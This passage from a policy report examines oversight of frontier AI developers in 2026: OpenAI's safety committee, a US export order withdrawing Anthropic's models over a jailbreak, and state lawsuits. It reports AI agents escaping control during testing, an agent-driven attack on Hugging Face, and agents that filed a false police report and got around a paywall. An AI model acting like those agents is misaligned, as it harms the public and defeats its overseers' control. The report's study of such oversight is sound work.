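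The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site that graded OpenAI a year after the agreement, presents the disbanding as fact and places it just before the Hugging Face attack. The *Financial Times* placed it a few weeks after the attack, so even if OpenAI did disband the team, the disbanding couldn't have caused the attack.

Staff must also be willing to raise concerns. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who then wrote to the committee. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni say the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the attack, and Balesni was also involved in the investigation. The three deny leaking information about new model designs to the press and say they acted within the company's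 norms. Wang says she opened an executive's sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

The letter gives only the researchers' side, and a company can have good reasons to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information. Even a justified dismissal can make others keep quiet if they don't know the rules. Their silence would harm the committee, because it needs to hear from staff whose managers don't share their concerns. Neither the California agreement nor Delaware's published conditions protect employees who contact the committee.

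The researchers also urged OpenAI not to use their dismissal as an excuse to keep outside assessors away. A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the agreements with METR and three other organizations. If these assessors report to the committee as well as to managers, the committee will have a source of information that doesn't depend on the company's employees.

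OpenAI's written procedures could cause a simpler failure. Its Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. According to Not For Private Gain, in September 2026 the framework still didn't mention the committee's power to stop a model within the risk thresholds, although OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year. In August, the company announced that it would update the framework.

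### Two boards with mostly the same members

In early September 2026, all of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter were also directors of the company. These nine must serve the nonprofit's mission, but as company directors they must also consider the company's shareholders, except on safety and security. At a single meeting, they may have to ignore the cost of delaying a model when they discuss its safety and then consider that cost when they discuss the budget.

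The agreement requires the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers to provide yearly training on these duties. Training can help directors who misunderstand their duties, but it will probably do less for a director who understands them and still finds it hard to disregard the cost of a delay.

Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten, including the heads of companies that are major customers. One is D'Angelo, who was on the committee in 2024 and whose company Quora runs Poe, a platform that uses OpenAI's models. A customer might want better models sooner but might also suffer if one of them misbehaved, so we can't infer from the tie how he would vote. The tie is still a reason for the committee to publish who takes part in each decision.

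The nonprofit has its own financial interest in the company's growth. After the restructuring it held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. In the eight-week example, its share of the company's $700 million loss from waiting would be about $182 million. It will also receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaigners worry that this gives the committee a reason to favor speed. The money is for charitable work, so a director could sincerely regard it as good for humanity, which may make the conflict harder to notice.

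On September 9, 2026, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, to its board and to the committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment met the agreement's requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit, about seven weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that it was a public relations move during the uproar over the company's safety. That may explain the timing, but the appointment could still improve the company's oversight.

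Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where, according to the OpenAI Foundation, he will stay out of matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. His background lets him judge much of the technical evidence himself, which should give the committee more real authority. He is also unlikely to have joined just to approve what managers propose. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His rough personal estimates of that risk were 4% over the next year and 15% over three years.

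If the committee's other members haven't changed since 2024, three of the five are still directors of the company. To win a majority vote, Kolter and Christiano would need to persuade at least one of those three. A law could make the committee more independent by requiring most of its members, not only its chair, to come from outside the company's board.

### What outsiders can check

Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Paragraph 17 of the agreement provides one opportunity for this by requiring the company to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward its mission.

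The first anniversary of the restructuring passed on October 28, 2026, and no such report appears to have come out by early December. Not For Private Gain had found none in September. The agreement sets no exact date, so OpenAI could argue that it will report after its first full calendar year. The report also doesn't have to cover the committee, since the agreement requires evidence of progress toward the mission without listing what to include.

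A useful report would list each delay the committee asked for, with its length and a general reason. It would also say how many meetings the committee held, how many staff it had, and how it learned about serious incidents. OpenAI could leave out technical details that might help an attacker or a competitor. The attorneys general could ask for the full version at their regular meetings with the company, but what happens at those meetings isn't public.

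On the public evidence, the committee has real power over releases and has used it at least twice. It is only partly independent. The chair and one other member serve only the nonprofit, but most members probably serve on both boards. Its access to information looks weakest. Nobody has shown that it heard the warnings before July, and if it first heard them that month, it had little chance of acting in time.

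These judgments rest mainly on statements by OpenAI and by campaigners who opposed its restructuring. Evidence that the committee intervened privately could change them in its favor. If it had warned managers in June and been ignored, the problem would be enforcement rather than information.

One committee also can't show how often this design works. There is no similar developer without such a committee to compare OpenAI with, and its directors might have delayed the same models under the old voluntary rules. A different chair might have used the same powers more often, or never. The agreement was nine months old when OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the system's newness may partly explain the incident.

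States may find it hard to obtain a similar agreement from other developers. A charity controlled OpenAI, and the company needed permission to restructure, which gave two attorneys general bargaining power. A developer that has always been an ordinary company does not need that permission. To give such a developer's safety committee the same power, a state would probably have to pass a law. That law could include the penalty, the dismissal protection and the duty to report disagreements that California's agreement lacks.

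## How governments have used their powers over AI developers

Governments have sometimes acted against AI developers without waiting for new safety laws. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another, using powers Congress had not designed for AI safety. Florida and California sued OpenAI the same year under general laws on business practices and public nuisance.

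### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026 Anthropic's most capable models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Only selected organizations could use Mythos, which was exceptionally good at hacking. Fable had the same underlying abilities but more safeguards, and anyone could use it.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees. The government did not publish the letter, but an official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone (Cody, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026).

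The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the jailbreak was used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

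Two weeks later the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1, 19 days after the letter.

The likely legal basis was a 2018 export control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly sent such letters to companies exporting chips to China, but never one as broad as this.

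Export law let the government act within hours, but it is a poor tool for making AI safer because it controls who may receive a technology, not how safe it is. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users. A company that had verified its users' nationality could have kept selling to Americans, including any who wanted to misuse the model.

This case comes closer than the voluntary delays to showing a regulator overriding a developer's commercial interest. Anthropic disagreed with the order and had resisted earlier requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Without the order, the company would almost certainly have kept the model on sale. It is much less clear that withdrawing it was safer.

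### Whether the withdrawal made people safer

The government had a reasonable case for acting. Anyone who fully bypassed Fable's safeguards would have had the hacking abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. A technique that finds only minor flaws today might lead to a more dangerous one, and Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a jailbreak that worked broadly. The government also had reason to keep the details secret, because publishing them could help attackers. Unlike the nuclear regulator at Davis-Besse, the Commerce Department did not wait for proof of danger.

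Some critics accept part of this defense. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the administration's secrecy dangerous but says its action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Cody, however, points out that comparable abilities remained available elsewhere. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, withdrawing Fable did little to stop attackers from finding them. The order also took Mythos away from people who wanted to find and fix security flaws before attackers had an equally capable model, so for two weeks it may have hurt defenders more than attackers.

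Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. Other releases could continue if the government applied the standard only to models with hacking abilities like Fable's. But the government hadn't published a standard, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was limited in this way. By contrast, when the FDA held back thalidomide, it told the company what was missing from its application.

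The timing also made the order more disruptive than necessary. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. An objection then would not have interrupted any customers, but by June 12, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people had access to the model.

The commitments Anthropic made afterwards may have the longest-lasting effect. It promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Testing before release could catch a problem while it is still easy to fix. However, these promises came out of a private negotiation, and no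 statute defines what Anthropic must do to keep them.

### The request to OpenAI

On June 24, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government had asked the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. Altman said the government would approve customers one by one.

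OpenAI began the limited release on June 26, and Altman publicly called the change "bad news". Twelve days later, on July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

The government made a request to OpenAI without issuing a formal order. As the Center for American Progress argues, OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It seems to have reacted much as the paper mills in Shimshack and Ward's study did when a regulator fined another mill. Its response also fits the escalation ladder. Anthropic had received an order after resisting a request, so OpenAI had good reason to think it might receive one too.

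This case is better evidence than Anthropic's that a government can delay a release for safety. OpenAI had planned an open launch and said publicly that it changed the plan at the government's request, so there is little doubt about the cause. Nobody was relying on GPT-5.6 yet. The trusted partners also had 12 days to look for flaws in their own systems before attackers could use the model, although that is little time to fix many of them.

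OpenAI accepted the restriction but said it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) by RANE, a risk intelligence company. RANE warns that restrictions like this could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

### Security, politics or favoritism

An executive order of June 2 called for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully create a mandatory licensing system without a statute authorizing it. By the end of the month, some observers thought the administration had created one in practice, including Lee (2026) in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*.

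The administration disputes this. A White House official told CNBC that it does not provide approvals for releases by private companies. That may be formally true, but it is hard to reconcile with what Altman told his staff. In mid-July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cited two people who said that the government had begun deciding which companies could use new models early.

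The government reportedly finished its framework in early August. It still hadn't published the framework by October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had been allowed to see it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.

When a government acts without published criteria, people can reasonably suspect other motives. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February, after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June order continued this feud. Just Security is more cautious, but says it isn't clear why the government singled out Anthropic's models.

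Two weeks later, the government also restricted OpenAI, a rival, which weakens the suspicion that it had acted against the first company out of dislike. It treated OpenAI more gently, but OpenAI had agreed to its request. Two cases aren't enough to establish a motive, and the government might have feared the models and also been readier to act against a company it disliked.

The Center for American Progress gives hypothetical examples of how a president could abuse this power. He could give his own party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other party, or hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor his family had invested in. Outsiders would struggle to detect such abuse as long as the rules and decisions are secret. The think tank wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, provided that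 the branch discloses the restriction and courts can review it.

Unpredictable decisions can also undermine safety. Kahn (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that customers, especially in Europe, learned from the episode not to depend on American models for anything essential. More companies began to consider models they could download and run themselves. The most capable of these are Chinese, and users can easily remove their safeguards. If many customers switched, a government that had stopped one model to prevent hacking would have encouraged the use of models that are easier to misuse. Published rules would reduce this problem by letting customers judge the risk of losing access.

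### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

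According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If both figures count the same kind of incident, the public had not heard about roughly two thirds of them. Some may have been trivial, but outsiders can't judge that without a description of each.

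The state claims that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, among other violations of the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta applies the economists' argument about externalities in his office's announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), saying that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

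#### Why the state used general law

Neither claim depends on SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The complaint's title cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, which can include breaches of other statutes. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which is close to the SB 53 offense of failing to follow a published safety framework.

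Bonta explained the suit by citing a general duty that also applies to makers of cars and toys: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". General law had advantages for him because SB 53 doesn't define a safe test environment or give the state power to halt a test. In a nuisance case, a court can order a company to stop causing a danger even if no law specifically describes it. Under general law, the state also doesn't have to show that the incidents met SB 53's narrow definitions.

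The drawback is that the court must decide for itself what OpenAI should have done. The state may also find it hard to show how serious the nuisance was. Hugging Face said the attackers accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models or applications. The complaint therefore relies heavily on the harm that future incidents might do, including to hospitals and power grids (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

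#### What OpenAI could lose

The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, about five minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a quarter. The court would have to find 122,000 violations by each defendant to reach the $610 million that would change the decision in the eight-week example.

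California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company misled. If OpenAI had misled a million customers, the same formula would give a penalty of $5 billion. The size of the penalty therefore depends mostly on how the court counts violations.

The state also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. The state may struggle to calculate those profits, since OpenAI earned nothing directly from the attack. A court order on how OpenAI may test its models could cost the company far more and would do more to protect the public.

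#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company took misalignment seriously and would keep sharing information with the attorney general.

Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes agents that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. News reports cited in the complaint attribute both incidents to Anthropic's models. This supports OpenAI's point that other developers have the same problem, but it doesn't excuse poor safeguards at OpenAI. If every developer tests carelessly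 because careful testing would slow it down, that strengthens the case for a rule covering all of them.

In January 2026, Bonta's office also opened an investigation into xAI over sexual images that people had made with its Grok model without the subjects' consent (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Launches Investigation into xAI, Grok*, 2026).

It is hard to credit the suit with changing OpenAI's behavior so far, because the company said in August that it was isolating its test environments and adding monitoring, before the state announced its investigation in September. Pressure from the state may still make OpenAI more likely to follow through.

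### Florida's suit

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1 over harm to ordinary ChatGPT users, especially children. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the suit the first of its kind by a state. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of putting speed to market ahead of safety, suppressing internal warnings and assuring users that a dangerous product was safe. These are still allegations, but they describe a conflict between profit and safety in which managers overruled people inside the company.

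Florida's complaint against OpenAI and Sam Altman has ten counts, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure, as well as damages and the surrender of profits.

Florida is also trying to hold Altman personally liable for what the Florida Attorney General calls reckless and willful conduct. Executives covered by Britain's Senior Managers Regime also risk their own money, but they know in advance what they are responsible for, whereas Florida has to persuade a court after the event that Altman is liable. A separate criminal investigation concerns conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

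### Laws written for AI

Laws written specifically for frontier AI have a much shorter enforcement record. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but it admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

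OpenAI wrote the sentence, interpreted it and judged whether the model met the condition, which shows the weakness of letting developers write their own rules. A watchdog can complain, but only the attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53.

The European Commission was due to gain its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so it has had little time to use them.

### Speed and explanation

| | Anthropic's models | GPT-5.6 | Florida's suit | California's suit |
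|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power used | Export controls | A request, with the threat of an order | Consumer protection, negligence and nuisance law | Unfair competition and nuisance law |
| How fast | Anthropic complied the same day | OpenAI changed its launch plan before release | Depends on the courts | Filed 17 weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack |
| What changed | Models withdrawn for up to 19 days; Anthropic promised tests before release | Limited release for 12 days | Case pending | Case pending |
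| Reasons given in public | Almost none | A general concern about cybersecurity | A complaint of over 80 pages | A detailed complaint |
| Whose interest | National security, though critics suspect a political feud | National security | ChatGPT users, especially children | Anyone who depends on connected computers |

The fastest actions came with the least explanation. Some of that is unavoidable, since lawyers need time to gather evidence and a dangerous release may have to be stopped before they finish. But the government could have stopped the models first, published its reasons soon afterwards, and asked a court or an independent panel to review the order within days, as proposals for safety officers inside companies would require.

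The state suits are open to challenge but very slow. Seventeen weeks is slightly longer than the average gap between major model releases. If California's case took two years, OpenAI could release six or seven more major models before the judgment. A court can issue a temporary order sooner, but the state would first have to convince a judge that it was likely to win.

### What officials can find out for themselves

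California's suit also shows how much a regulator depends on the company it is investigating. The state learned of the 80 incidents because OpenAI told it. According to the complaint, when the state subpoenaed more information, OpenAI sent some public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI's spokesperson called the company's cooperation constructive. A court can force OpenAI to hand over more, but that takes time.

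The complaint names eight state lawyers besides Bonta but no technical staff, which is normal for a legal document. However, the case will depend on technical questions, such as whether a particular test environment could have contained the agents. Other states may be able to share the work. The Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that a coalition of attorneys general was also demanding answers about the attack.

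The federal government has more expertise. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI is not an independent evaluator, because it depends on the companies' consent and describes itself as the industry's main point of contact in government.

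Hatheway also explains why governments struggle to build their own capacity. Private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, where salaries are much higher. Even METR, a nonprofit, receives computing credits from the developers whose models it tests. She proposes a network of independent laboratories with stable funding, which would test models before and after release.

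The shortage of skilled people may not be decisive, though. Anthropic says Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body, helped test Fable before the launch. The US government also took part and had better access to the model than any court would have, so it is surprising that its objection came after the release. Perhaps someone discovered the jailbreak only then, or perhaps the testers' findings never reached the officials who could stop the model, which would resemble the failure inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. The public cannot know which happened unless the government publishes its reasons.

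### Governments with their own interests in AI

Governments also buy AI, promote it and compete over it. The US government describes its goal as "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In December 2025 the president issued an executive order against state AI laws, and the Commerce Department was due to publish a list of the most "onerous" ones by March 11, 2026. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* named laws in Colorado and California among the likely targets. Three months after that deadline, the department ordered Anthropic to withdraw its models. It was therefore responsible for both promoting AI and restricting it, as the Atomic Energy Commission had been for nuclear power.

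An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a federal lawsuit may make a state more cautious about enforcing one. California's approach may have another advantage here, because laws on unfair competition and nuisance are much older than AI and apply to every business. The federal government would find it harder to attack them as burdens on AI. Congress could still limit them, but according to Barmann, it has yet to pass a comprehensive AI bill that both OpenAI and Anthropic support.

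The government is also a customer of AI developers, which creates a different conflict. Its dispute with Anthropic began over what the Pentagon could do with the company's models, which Anthropic refused to let it use for autonomous warfare. Anthropic still relies heavily on federal contracts. Such reliance lets officials pressure a developer without using any regulatory power, and they can do this as easily to weaken a safeguard as to demand one.

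The government could also become a part owner. Kahn relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. In the eight-week example, waiting costs the company $700 million, so a 5% owner would lose about $35 million, while waiting avoids $1.8 billion of expected harm. That loss alone would be a poor reason to allow the release. The greater danger is political, because a president who had presented the stake as a way for voters to share in AI's profits would not want to be blamed for a fall in its value.

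State attorneys general have interests too. Voters elect them in California and Florida, and suing an unpopular company can win votes. California also benefits from having so many AI companies, which it acknowledges in its complaint by calling the state a global hub for the technology industry. But attorneys general have to prove their claims to a judge, and OpenAI's lawyers can contest them. Anthropic had no comparable hearing before it shut down its models in June.
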